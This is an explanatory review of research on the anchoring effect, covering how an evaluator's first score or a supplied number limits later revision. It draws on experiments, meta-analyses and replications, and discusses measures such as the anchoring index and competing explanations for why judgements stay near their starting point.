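# Anchoring in Expert Evaluation: How First Assessments Persist Through Later Revision

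## What is anchoring, and how can it be detected in an evaluator?

Anchoring, or the anchoring effect, is the shift of a judgement towards a number or verdict already in someone's mind, which psychologists call the anchor. It matters to anyone who relies on marks, scores, sentences or diagnoses, because evaluators often have a number or verdict in mind before they decide. An examiner, for instance, may have seen a colleague's mark or may be revising a score from the week before.

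The best-known demonstration of anchoring used a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate various percentages, including the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. An experimenter spun the wheel in front of the participants, who said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number that came up, then moved up or down from that number to reach their own estimate. The wheel looked random, but the blog post *The Irrationality of Price Anchoring* (2011) quotes a later account in which Kahneman recalled building it to stop only at 10 or 65 and recruiting students at the University of Oregon to watch it spin. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce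 the effect.

Most later experiments copy the two steps, a comparison with the anchor and then an estimate. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review of this research, explain that the comparison makes sure participants attend to the anchor. The comparison isn't strictly necessary. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, had students draw a slip of paper from a bag. The slips carried the number 1,930, except in a control group, whose slips had no number. Some students compared 1,930 with the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then everyone estimated how many countries belonged to the United Nations. Even the students who had thought about 1,930 only in connection with physicians guessed higher than the control group. A no-anchor group like this is useful because the two medians from the wheel show that 10 and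 65 drove the answers apart, but not how far each number moved them.

Chapman and Johnson found that researchers used "anchoring" to mean the experimental procedure, the result, or the mental process behind the result. The result is what an outsider can measure. Several processes could bring a judgement close to an anchor, and psychologists still disagree about them.

### Measuring the pull

Twenty percentage points sounds like a lot, but the size of the shift means little without the distance between the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), proposed an index that takes account of both:

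anchoring index = (median estimate with the high anchor − median estimate with the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the two groups' answers were as far apart as the anchors.

Jacowitz and Kahneman also found a way to choose anchors of comparable strength for very different questions. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), they studied 156 students at Berkeley, 53 of whom formed a calibration group that estimated 15 uncertain quantities without an anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates became the low and high anchors for the other 103 students. The average anchoring index was 0.49, which Yasseri and Reher (2019) cite as a benchmark in *Fooling with facts*. By that standard, the wheel had a fairly modest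 effect, though its number was also more obviously uninformative.

A variant of the index measures the effect of each anchor separately, but it requires an unanchored control group. It takes the median of the anchored group minus the median of the control group, and divides that by the anchor minus the control median. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* had no control estimates, because people found it hard to estimate the prevalence of these diseases without a hint, so it used an official prevalence figure instead. With this substitution, if people would have overestimated the prevalence without an anchor, the index counts that error as an effect of the anchor.

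An anchor can pull a judgement in the right direction, by luck or because it contains information, so pull is different from error. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put a version of the African question to 2,058 Americans, asking for the number of countries instead of the percentage. People who saw the anchor 12 gave an average answer of 26.36, and people who saw 65 gave 48.22. Applying the index formula to these averages gives about 0.41, so the anchors clearly mattered. But 54 African states belong to the United Nations, so the average answer under the high anchor was much closer to the truth than the average under the low one.

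All of these indices describe groups, and attempts to identify anchored individuals have had poor results. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, pooled 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered more than one anchoring question. If some people were generally prone to anchoring, those strongly affected on one question would tend to be strongly affected on others. The average correlation between questions was only 0.126, well below 0.3, a common minimum for a usable measure. A short quiz with arbitrary anchors is therefore of little use for identifying which examiner on a panel is prone to anchoring.

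### Three kinds of anchor

Chapman and Johnson give two reasons for preferring arbitrary anchors, such as the number on the wheel. First, any influence from an uninformative number is clearly a bias. Second, it is harder to argue that participants took the number as a hint because they assumed the experimenter had a reason to mention it. In one study they describe, participants estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe after considering a number built from their own phone number, which had no bearing on the date.

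Evaluators sometimes see arbitrary numbers, but more often they see another person's verdict, which differs because that person may know something relevant. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, begins with a judge who is unsure what sentence to give and keeps hearing the prosecutor's demand for 34 months. The prosecutor is partisan but has also read the file. Similarly, Wilson and colleagues note that sellers often base listing prices on appraisals, so it is "not surprising" that estate agents used the listing price when valuing a house.

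An evaluator is sometimes right to move towards a colleague's verdict. Suppose two examiners are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The best estimate from their two marks is the average, so an examiner should move halfway towards the other's mark. Across many such examiners, the anchoring index would be about 0.5 without any of the pull being error, even though this is higher than the wheel's 0.36, which was all error. When an anchor is informative, a pull towards it therefore does not show that the evaluator made an error unless the pull is too strong.

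There is some evidence that people respond differently to another person's prediction than to a bare fact. Yasseri and Reher ran their experiment inside a mobile game in which players predict things like share prices and flight times. On 42 questions, some players unlocked a true but selective hint, such as last week's highest or lowest price. On 12 other questions, the hint was an invented prediction attributed to a named member of the game's team. The invented predictions moved answers consistently more than the facts did. The two sets used different questions, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat all anchors as interchangeable.

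An evaluator's own earlier score differs from an anchor supplied by someone else. The closest case in Tversky and Kahneman's paper is an experiment in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the sequence starting with 8 × 7 × 6, and 512 among those who saw it starting with 1 × 2 × 3. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently made their own anchor from the first few steps of the multiplication and then didn't adjust far enough from it.

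Still, a considered score differs from an estimate made in five seconds of arithmetic. The examiner has read the whole piece, perhaps written comments to justify the mark, and may be embarrassed to change it, all of which could make the score harder to revise than an estimate that began with a number on a wheel. But knowing the reasons for a score could also make it easier to revise. An examiner who deducted ten marks for a missing appendix can simply restore them when the appendix turns up, while a participant who was shown a number on a wheel has no such reasoning to undo. Chapman and Johnson report one study in which people gave more accurate confidence intervals when they started from their own best guess than when they started from somebody else's. The wheel experiment therefore makes it plausible that first scores limit later revision, but it can't establish that they do, or by how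 much.

Real evaluations often mix these anchors. In a judge-advisor task, a person makes an estimate, hears someone else's, and may then revise. Röseler and colleagues excluded such tasks from their analysis because both estimates may serve as anchors. A peer reviewer who scores a paper and then reads the other reviewers' scores is in the same position. Almost anything the reviewer does next could be called anchoring, since keeping the score could reflect anchoring on it and changing it could reflect anchoring on the other scores.

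### Why a score that barely moves proves little

Suppose a reviewer gives a paper 4 out of 10 and keeps that score after the authors send a rebuttal, a reply to the reviewers before final scores are settled. The reviewer may have been anchored, but the rebuttal may also have been weak, or it may have addressed a point that had barely lowered the score. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) adds another possibility, the "author mistake" confounder, in which a reviewer fully accepts the correction but still marks the authors down for having made the mistake. Liu and colleagues treat this as distinct from anchoring because it reflects the reviewer's opinion of the authors, not of the paper. The conference's records show the same unchanged score in every case, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

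Anchoring can be detected by comparing revised scores with control scores. An evaluator gives an initial score before the later information arrives and a revised score afterwards. Control scores come from comparable evaluators who had all the information from the start and so never gave an initial score. If only the information matters, and not the order in which it arrived, the revised scores should match the control scores on average. If they differ in the direction of the initial scores, that difference is the anchoring effect.

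A working conference can't easily produce control scores, because its organisers can't set the quality of the papers or the strength of the rebuttals. Each rebuttal also answers a particular review, so a control reviewer can't receive one without first writing a review, which would create the initial score that the control group is supposed to lack. Liu and colleagues got around these problems by running a mock review of a single invented paper.

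The comparison yields a simple measure, the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (revised score − initial score) ÷ (control score − initial score)

In an invented example, twenty examiners mark a dissertation whose data appendix is missing, and their average is 52 out of 100. When the appendix turns up, they mark the dissertation again and the average rises to 60. Another twenty examiners, assigned at random, mark the complete dissertation from the start and give it an average of 68. The first group closed (60 − 52) ÷ (68 − 52) = 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 of the gap, so its revision was half as large as the appendix warranted.

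The size of a revision is uninformative without the control score. If the examiners with the complete dissertation had averaged 60, the first group's eight-mark rise would have been a full revision, with a share of 1. If the appendix had been worth only two marks to any examiner, a rise from 52 to 54 would also have been a full revision, even if the student thought the examiners were being stubborn.

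The share of the gap closed is closely related to the anchoring index. With the initial score as the anchor, applying the one-anchor version of the index to the averages gives (60 − 68) ÷ (52 − 68) = 0.5. The index is always 1 minus the share of the gap closed, so it measures the part of the gap that remains after revision.

Random variation can make the calculation unreliable. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 10, the difference between the averages of two groups of twenty has a standard error of about 3.2 marks. A shortfall of 8 marks between revised and control scores is large compared with that error. But if the gap between initial and control scores is only 2 marks, the calculated share could be almost any number, even negative or well above 1, and anchoring is nearly undetectable even where it exists. This is one reason Liu and colleagues designed their paper so that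 the flawed and corrected versions differed as much as possible.

Accuracy is measured against the true score, which is the average mark the work would get from a very large number of independent markings. The control score can differ from the true score, because examiners with the complete dissertation might be too impressed by a thick appendix. If the dissertation's true score were 61, the anchored examiners' marks of 60 would be more accurate than the control examiners' marks of 68, even though the anchored examiners had stayed near their first assessment and given the appendix less weight than they would have on a fresh reading. These are three separate findings, and each needs its own evidence.

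Anchoring is hard to detect in a single examiner because nobody can read the same dissertation for the first time both with and without its appendix. If the examiner read it without the appendix first, we can never observe the control score, which is the score they would have given had the work arrived complete. The nearest substitute is to give one examiner many pieces of work, randomly choosing which arrive complete and which arrive in two stages, and compare the average scores. Without such a test, accusing an examiner of anchoring on the basis of one score is a guess.

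### Anchoring and its neighbours

Several other biases can leave a mark too low after good news arrives. For example, a teacher about to read a history essay might get a note from a colleague alleging that the pupil copied it from an older sibling. The teacher gives it 50. Then the pupil hands in a missing page of sources, and the colleague withdraws the note, which was about a different pupil. The teacher raises the mark to 54. Other teachers, who had the complete essay from the start and never heard about the note, give it 65.

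Part of the 11-mark shortfall may be anchoring, where the teacher has the number 50 in mind and doesn't move far enough from it. But the teacher may also still half-believe that the pupil copied, even though the only evidence for it has been discredited. This is called belief perseverance, and it could happen even if the teacher had not yet given a mark.

Confirmation bias concerns how people look for evidence and read it. The suspicious teacher goes through the essay again hunting for phrases too polished for a fifteen-year-old, and skims the clumsy paragraphs that suggest the pupil wrote it alone. The halo effect is the spread of an impression from one quality to others. If the teacher also marks down the essay's layout, which has nothing to do with copying, a bad impression of the pupil's honesty has leaked into an unrelated judgement. (Some writers call the negative version the horn effect.)

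Contrast works in the opposite direction from anchoring. If a marker reads an essay straight after the best one in the pile, anchoring on the previous high mark would raise the new essay's mark, which psychologists call assimilation, while contrast would lower it because the essay looks weaker by comparison. The two effects can occur together and offset each other, so a marker who shows no net effect of the previous essay may still be influenced by both.

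The share of the gap closed combines the effects of all these causes. Here it is (54 − 50) ÷ (65 − 50), or about 0.27, but we can't tell from that figure whether the number 50, the lingering suspicion or the brilliant essay before it was responsible. A better design would remove the causes other than anchoring one by one. Giving both groups the essays in the same order controls for contrast. Leaving out the false note removes the belief that might persevere, and having different people mark argument and layout keeps an impression of one from influencing the mark for the other.

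Confirmation bias is harder to separate from anchoring, because it may be part of how anchoring works. Chapman and Johnson point out that people who compare something with an anchor tend to look for similarities between the two, much as people testing a hunch look for evidence in its favour. A teacher who rereads an essay with a mark of 50 in mind and notices mainly the faults of a 50-mark essay is showing both biases, and comparing final marks will not separate them.

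## How large is the effect, and where does it fail to appear?

Anchoring effects are large on average and among the easier ones in psychology to replicate, but their size depends on where the anchor comes from and whether people think about it. The broadest estimate comes from Schley and Weingarten's (2026) meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. They collected 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of them from comparisons between a high and a low anchor, and found an average of 0.825 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884).

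The unit is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, with a correction for small samples. Suppose two groups of examiners mark the same essay, one after seeing a high mark and the other after seeing a low one, and individual marks have a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.825 would put the two averages about 8 marks apart. If the marks follow a bell curve, a random examiner from the high-anchor group would give a higher mark than one from the low-anchor group about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the anchors had no effect. If both anchors had equal effects, each moved the average by about 4 marks.

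The confidence interval is narrow because so many studies went into the average, so it doesn't show that most of them found an effect close to 0.825. An estimated 94 per cent or so of the variation between results (a statistic called I²) reflects real differences in the size of the effect, rather than the luck of who took part. The average may therefore not describe any particular experiment, let alone an examiners' meeting.

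Averages of published work also tend to be too high, because studies that find nothing are more likely to go unpublished. Statisticians can partly correct for this, for instance by checking whether small studies report suspiciously large effects. Schley and Weingarten found that the effect remained large after they allowed for extensive publication bias, and their earlier preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the reduction as small. But any such correction relies on assumptions about the missing studies, so a large replication with a method fixed in advance is better evidence.

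Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested anchoring at 36 sites with 6,344 participants, using four questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's list. Their paper, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, was part of Many Labs, a project that retested 13 psychological effects. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, which is almost identical to Hedges' g in samples this large.

| Question | Effect size (d) | I² across the 36 samples |
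|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 2.42 | 40% |
| Height of Mount Everest | 2.23 | 75% |
| Population of Chicago | 1.79 | 91% |
| Distance from San Francisco to New York | 1.17 | 64% |

Every sample showed a statistically significant anchoring effect on every question. The size of the effect on the Chicago question varied between sites, perhaps because some participants knew more about the city than others. I² for that question was nearly as high as in the meta-analysis, so a high I² does not necessarily mean that the effect is absent from some samples. The effect differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between the United States and other countries.

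These effects are far above 0.825, but they don't necessarily show that anchoring is even stronger than the meta-analysis suggests. The LessWrong post *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* points out that Klein and colleagues told participants whether the true value was above or below the anchor, rather than asking them. Someone told that Chicago has more than a certain number of people ought to use that fact, so some of the shift was probably sensible.

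The post also compares the raw answers with those from 1995. On all four questions, the gap between the high and low groups was smaller in the replication, even though the reported effect size was larger. The answers may have varied less in the replication, which would raise d because d divides the gap by that variation. Or the difference may come from how Klein and colleagues calculated the original effect size, which was an average correlation across 15 questions. Either way, estimating how many marks a candidate loses because of an anchor requires the raw shift as well as the effect size.

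### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

In Schley and Weingarten's data, the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random or measured something different from the target. It was also weaker when researchers paid for accuracy, tried to counteract the bias, or told participants whether the answer was above or below the anchor. That last finding is hard to reconcile with Many Labs, where participants had the same information and the effects were very large.

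Comparisons across studies can mislead, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled 53 studies of how anchors affect the price people would pay or accept for something. The average correlation between anchor and price was 0.31 when no real money was involved, 0.24 when there was a chance that a choice would count, and 0.16 when everyone made at least one choice for real. Incentives may not explain these differences, because studies of expensive goods mostly used hypothetical prices, and studies also differed in their anchors, settings and participants. After adjusting for such features, Li and colleagues found no discernible effect of incentives.

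Random assignment deals with this problem more directly. If researchers randomly choose who gets paid for accuracy, and everyone sees the same questions and anchors, only payment and chance can explain a difference between the groups. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants that tested many such factors. Mental load and more extreme anchors increased anchoring. Attempts at debiasing reduced it, as did making the anchor less informative about the answer. Incentives had little or no effect, and neither did the precision of the anchor, information about the direction of the answer, or a page break between anchor and estimate.

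The metastudy therefore disagrees with the meta-analysis about incentives and directional information. The randomised result deserves more weight on both. On incentives, it also agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's original finding, though a payment for accuracy in an experiment isn't much like the pressures on a working examiner. Participants who felt they knew more about a subject were less anchored, but that result is still a correlation because the researchers couldn't randomly assign existing knowledge.

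The effect of mental load on anchoring is less certain than the metastudy alone suggests. In three replications with 657 participants in total, Röseler (2024) found robust anchoring but no evidence that load changed it. Forewarning and need for cognition, which is roughly how much people enjoy thinking hard, also made no detectable difference. The two results on load may be compatible, since experiments of that size could miss a modest effect that would be detectable with 1,968 people.

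### Numbers in the background

A more surprising claim is that a number can act as an anchor even if nobody considers it as a possible answer. In a 2008 paper, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that people thought an American football player was more likely to make a successful tackle when he wore number 94 instead of 54. If the claim is right, candidate numbers on exam scripts might be affecting marks.

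The claim that incidental numbers in the environment anchor people's judgments has not held up. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 2008 work, both of which failed. Many Labs 2, the successor to Klein and colleagues' project, found an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.30 in the original. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?* (Shanks and colleagues, 2020) describes three studies in which background numbers had no significant effect on price estimates, while the usual two-step procedure produced robust anchoring.

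Earlier published studies had suggested a much stronger effect. In Replication Index's re-analysis of them, *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, 73 per cent of the results were significant. But the smaller studies reported larger effects, which is typical of selective publication, and the corrected estimate was close to zero. The most convincing exception was an analysis of 1,477 classic cars sold at auction, where the price of the previous car had a small effect (d of about 0.2) on the price of the next. However, bidders had presumably just been following the previous sale, so its price was hardly incidental to them.

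Numbers that flash by too quickly to read seem to have no anchoring effect either. Two earlier papers had reported effects under opposite conditions. One team asked participants to take their time, while the other found an effect only when participants had to hurry. Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021) repeated both experiments with larger samples in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*.

In the version without time pressure, 165 people looked at a string of letters while the number 10,000 or 40,000 flashed up for 33 milliseconds at a time, and then estimated the price of a mid-range car. The average estimate was €19,374 in the group shown 40,000 and €24,385 in the group shown 10,000, a non-significant difference in the opposite direction to what anchoring predicts. Participants later identified the flashed numbers slightly more often than chance would allow, so some had probably seen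 them, but the estimates still showed no anchoring. The version that tested time pressure used 17-millisecond flashes and 170 people, and also found no significant effect, whether or not participants were hurried. Together, the replications put the effect between −0.21 and 0.22 standard deviations, so a very small one remains possible.

*What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* reports five experiments in which anchoring appeared only when participants got both a number and phrases meant to bring related ideas to mind. Neither affected later estimates on its own.

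### Openly random numbers

Random numbers are a harder case, because participants do think about them and have every reason to ignore them. The LessWrong post reviews the best-known example, a 2003 experiment by the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the highest price they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more for every product.

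A Swedish team got similar results in 2010, but two other teams that generated the anchor by rolling dice in front of participants found no effect. This may be because dice are more visibly random than a social security number, or because both dice experiments asked people for a selling price instead of a buying price.

Neither explanation is complete. In *Anchors as Semantic Primes in Value Construction*, participants named the payment they would want for listening to annoying sounds, a kind of selling price, and randomly drawn numbers still shifted their answers, though less than in the 2003 experiment.

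In 1999, Chapman and Johnson tested whether people take even a social security number as a hint by asking participants what they thought of the anchors. About 34 per cent thought they were informative. According to the LessWrong post, the correlation between anchor and answer was four times weaker in this group than among everyone else, though it should have been stronger if people were using the anchors as hints.

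The pooled evidence suggests that random anchors have a weak effect. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.205 between anchor and price in 23 studies with openly random anchors, and 0.415 in 10 studies where the anchor had some relevance, such as a price that somebody else had supposedly paid. These correspond to effects of roughly 0.4 and 0.9 on the scale of the main meta-analysis.

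Across all 53 studies the correlation was 0.267. That is roughly 0.55 on the same scale as Schley and Weingarten's average, and about two-thirds of its size. Later studies tended to find smaller effects than earlier ones. If true effects follow a bell curve, Li and colleagues' estimate of how much they vary implies that 95 per cent of them lie between correlations of about −0.2 and 0.7, and that about one experiment in seven would have no anchoring effect or a reversed one.

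Anchoring is weakest where any influence is clearly a bias and stronger where some of it is justified, which is awkward for anyone worried about evaluators. A colleague's mark will probably influence an examiner more than a roll of the dice would, but the 0.825 figure does not estimate how much of that influence is a mistake.

### Why nobody can pick out the anchoring-prone

Röseler and colleagues found little consistency overall in who gets anchored across their collection of more than 50,000 estimates. Some of the studies did seem to measure a stable trait, but in most of these, people's scores tracked how large their estimates were in general. If every anchor in a quiz is too high, someone who habitually guesses big numbers will land near the anchor each time and look highly suggestible, even if they ignored the anchors completely.

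The usual remedy for a noisy test is to add questions. If k questions have an average correlation of r with each other, the reliability of the whole test should be

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the average correlation of 0.126 that Röseler and colleagues found, a 17-question test should have a reliability of 17 × 0.126 ÷ (1 + 16 × 0.126), or about 0.71, which is respectable. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) gave 78 participants a test with 17 usable questions, such as the weight of a polar bear and the top speed of a German train. Each participant got a mixture of high and low anchors, so that a general tendency to give high estimates wouldn't be mistaken for anchoring.

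Anchoring appeared on 14 of the 17 questions, even though Weber and Röseler had explained the effect beforehand and asked participants to resist it. But the best of four scoring methods had a reliability of only 0.15. The other three had negative reliabilities, which Weber and Röseler treated as zero. The sample was small, but these results give no reason to think that a longer quiz would fix the low reliability.

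Noisy scores would also explain why studies linking anchoring to personality or intelligence keep contradicting each other. Suppose the true correlation between anchoring and some perfectly measured trait were 0.5. If the anchoring scores had a reliability of 0.15, researchers would on average observe a correlation of only 0.5 × √0.15, or about 0.19, and would need around 200 participants for a good chance of detecting it. The median study in Röseler and colleagues' collection had 151. People may also barely differ in their susceptibility to anchoring. If a strong anchor moves everyone by about the same amount, the effect will be large and easy to replicate, but the differences between people will be mostly noise.

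### What the experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, the experimenter supplied the anchor, so they can't show how strongly evaluators hold on to their own verdicts. Röseler's three replications also found robust effects for anchors that participants generated themselves, but these anchors were starting points rather than considered verdicts. Few participants across these experiments were experts. Röseler and colleagues had planned to compare experts with lay people, but none of their data sets contained expert estimates. Researchers have studied legal decisions more thoroughly and found average effects of 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without, according to Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*.

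Judge-advisor tasks, in which people can revise an estimate after hearing someone else's, resemble revising a mark more closely than ordinary anchoring quizzes do. Unlike the quizzes, they also produce reliable individual scores, with some people consistently moving further towards the advice than others. An examiner could therefore have a stable habit of sticking to first marks, even though nobody has found a stable proneness to anchoring in general. But without a control group that heard the advice before making any estimate, researchers can't tell whether such a habit is anchoring or justified confidence.

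## Why do judgements stay near their starting point?

In the earlier dissertation example, examiners raised their average mark from 52 to 60 after the missing appendix turned up, while those who had it from the start gave 68. Psychologists have several explanations for such a shortfall. The examiners may have moved up from 52 and stopped too soon. They may have kept remembering the dissertation's faults, or 68 may have come to feel like a higher mark than it did before. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they imply different remedies. Most of the evidence still concerns anchors that were supplied to people, so applying it to an examiner's own earlier mark usually involves some guesswork.

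### Stopping at the first plausible answer

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too early. This fits their multiplication experiment, but it doesn't explain why people stop when they do.

Epley and Gilovich (2006) proposed in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* that people stop adjusting an initial value once they reach one that seems plausible. For example, Americans who try to remember when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, knowing that it is too early. They try a slightly later year, then another, until one seems plausible. Someone who would accept any year from 1784 to 1796 stops at 1784, although the middle of that range is 1790.

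An anchor like 1776 is self-generated, meaning that people come up with it themselves. Epley and Gilovich originally argued that people adjust only from self-generated anchors. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants who described how they reached their answers mentioned adjusting only from anchors of this kind. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) reported that these adjustments tend to fall short.

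Suppose an examiner with the complete dissertation would consider any mark from 60 to 76 defensible. An examiner who started at 52 would move up and stop at 60, while one who started at 84 would come down and stop at 76. One who started at 61 wouldn't move at all, since 61 is already defensible. Vague marking criteria would increase the first mark's influence by widening the range, so that examiners stop further from its middle.

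If people stop adjusting early to save effort, paying them for accuracy should move them further from the anchor. In early experiments, payment had this effect with self-generated anchors but usually not with supplied ones, so many psychologists concluded that people don't adjust from supplied anchors at all. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) suggested instead that people often don't know which way to adjust. Someone who has guessed a little above an anchor, and then learns they will be paid for accuracy, may worry that they have gone too far. In one of the paper's experiments, when participants didn't know whether the answer was above or below the anchor, fewer than a third thought they had adjusted too little.

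In another experiment, 249 students answered ten questions. Some of them could win $100 for accuracy, and some knew whether each answer was above or below the anchor. The prize reduced anchoring on all ten questions among students who knew the direction, but had no overall effect among the rest. Knowing the direction also reduced anchoring by itself, from an average index of 0.51 to 0.32. In the metastudy of 1,968 people, however, directional information had little or no effect.

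Simmons and colleagues also ran two experiments that come closer to revising a mark. In one, 127 students answered eight questions and were then unexpectedly allowed to revise their answers, with a better chance of a prize if they were accurate. Students tended to move their answers further from an absurd anchor, such as 2005 for the first broadcast of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, but moved them slightly back towards a plausible one, such as 1995.

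The other experiment used a self-generated anchor, normal human body temperature. Some participants estimated the highest temperature ever recorded in a human, which is obviously above normal. Others estimated the average temperature of a bobcat, which could be above or below normal human temperature. When a prize became available, participants on average revised their estimates away from the anchor for the human record and towards it for the bobcat.

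If examiners behave the same way, they should revise further when they are sure whether new information should raise or lower their assessment. Supplying a missing appendix can usually only help, but a rebuttal might answer one criticism and reveal another weakness. The comparison is loose, though, because Simmons and colleagues gave participants a reason to try harder but no new evidence. They also measured how far people moved from the original anchor, not whether people's own first estimates limited their revisions.

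### Does more time help?

If people move away from an anchor step by step, interrupting them should leave them closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, expressed the idea as a formula. If someone pauses for the same time before each step and every step is the same size, then after time t:

adjustment = (t ÷ pause, rounded down) × step size, while steps remain

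adjustment = total number of steps × step size, once the person has taken them all

An examiner who starts at 52, raises the mark by two every three seconds and stops after four steps would have reached 56 after seven seconds and 60 after twelve. A seven-second deadline would therefore increase the anchoring effect.

Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four preregistered experiments with 898 people in total.

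| Task | People | Time allowed | Usual anchoring effect? | Stronger with less time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of rivers | 180 | 2 minutes for 30 questions, or no limit | Yes | No |
| Distances between cities | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds per question | No, reversed | No |
| Number of letters in a grid | 60 | 1 second per question, or no limit | No | No |
| General knowledge | 368 | 7 seconds per question, or no limit | Yes | No |

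Across the four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09. In the river experiment, people under time pressure gave answers that were on average 1,629 km longer for rivers with high anchors than for rivers with low ones. Without time pressure, the difference was 1,507 km, and chance could easily explain the gap between these two figures.

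The experiments with cities and letters are less informative because they produced no ordinary anchoring effect for time pressure to strengthen. In the cities experiment, people answered by clicking on a line, and they overshot so far that high anchors led to lower estimates. The best evidence therefore comes from the 548 people in the other two experiments. Even there, time pressure may have made people adjust faster instead of stopping earlier. People with the seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 seconds for those without it, but perhaps that was enough time to finish adjusting.

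The results count against one version of insufficient adjustment, in which people move steadily away from a supplied anchor but run out of time before they finish. They don't rule out the version Röseler and colleagues now favour, in which people overshoot and then come back. They also don't test Epley and Gilovich's claim about self-generated anchors, because the experimenters supplied every anchor.

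That claim has other problems. Epley and Gilovich reported that warning people about the bias made them adjust further from self-generated anchors, but a 2021 replication by Kroworsch and colleagues found evidence against this. Röseler's replications, described earlier, also found no sign that warnings or mental load mattered. People may still stop at the first plausible value, but there is now less reason to think that extra effort would make them adjust further. An exam board that only gives examiners longer to reconsider may see little change in their marks.

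### Changes that feel too large

People may also stay near an anchor because a big change feels extreme. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons tested this in seven preregistered studies with 5,279 participants (*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, 2018). In one study, people predicted the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. They could adjust the expert's prediction by at most six points plus the last digit of their own phone number, so the limit ranged from 6 to 15 points.

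Anyone who wanted to move by ten points but had a limit of six should have settled for six, so the proportion moving by at least six points should have been the same in both groups. It was 44 per cent with the six-point limit and 57 per cent with the 15-point limit. Six points apparently felt more extreme when it was the maximum. The prediction came from betting markets, so it was sensible to stay fairly close to it, but a phone number gave people no good reason to stay even closer.

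The limits might have acted as anchors themselves. To check this, Lewis and colleagues showed everyone the same row of possible answers and varied only which ones they could select. The result was similar. In their final study, on baseball, they removed the limits and first asked people whether the number of hits would be within a certain distance of the expert's prediction. People who considered a distance of one hit then changed the prediction by 2.8 hits on average, compared with 4.0 for those who considered nine.

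This is hard to explain if people stop at the first plausible value, since a limit further out shouldn't affect where they stop. The studies show that making a change seem more or less extreme alters how far people adjust, but they don't show how much of an ordinary anchoring effect comes from avoiding extremes.

If the same thing happens in marking, the rules for changing marks could affect the marks. Suppose an exam board requires special approval to change a mark by more than five. An examiner who would have added eight without the rule might then feel that adding four is bold, because it is close to the limit.

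### Remembering what fits the anchor

Mussweiler and Strack proposed that anchors work by changing which facts come to mind, a theory they call selective accessibility. Suppose someone has to say whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles. According to the theory, they begin by testing whether it could be about 1,200 miles long. As in confirmation bias, they look for evidence that fits, so they think of reasons why the river might be fairly short. Those reasons still come to mind easily when they estimate its length, so the estimate comes out too low.

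An examiner who asks "is this still a 52?" would similarly remember the muddled methods chapter before the excellent literature review. Written comments might make this worse if they mostly explain why the mark was low. The examiner would then adjust the mark too little because of an unrepresentative sample of memories, even without being stubborn or caring about the number 52.

In *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (1999), Chapman and Johnson reported five experiments supporting the idea that people look for what the anchor and the object have in common. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (2016), Bahník and Strack tested a less obvious prediction, that an anchor should add nothing if it brings to mind the same facts as the estimation question. They found that the anchoring effect disappeared in those cases.

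Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) tested selective accessibility more directly in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, where they tried to repeat a finding from an earlier paper, *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*. They ran four experiments with a test they proposed as a signature of selective accessibility, and a fifth with a different method. None of the five supported the theory, although anchoring itself was very robust.

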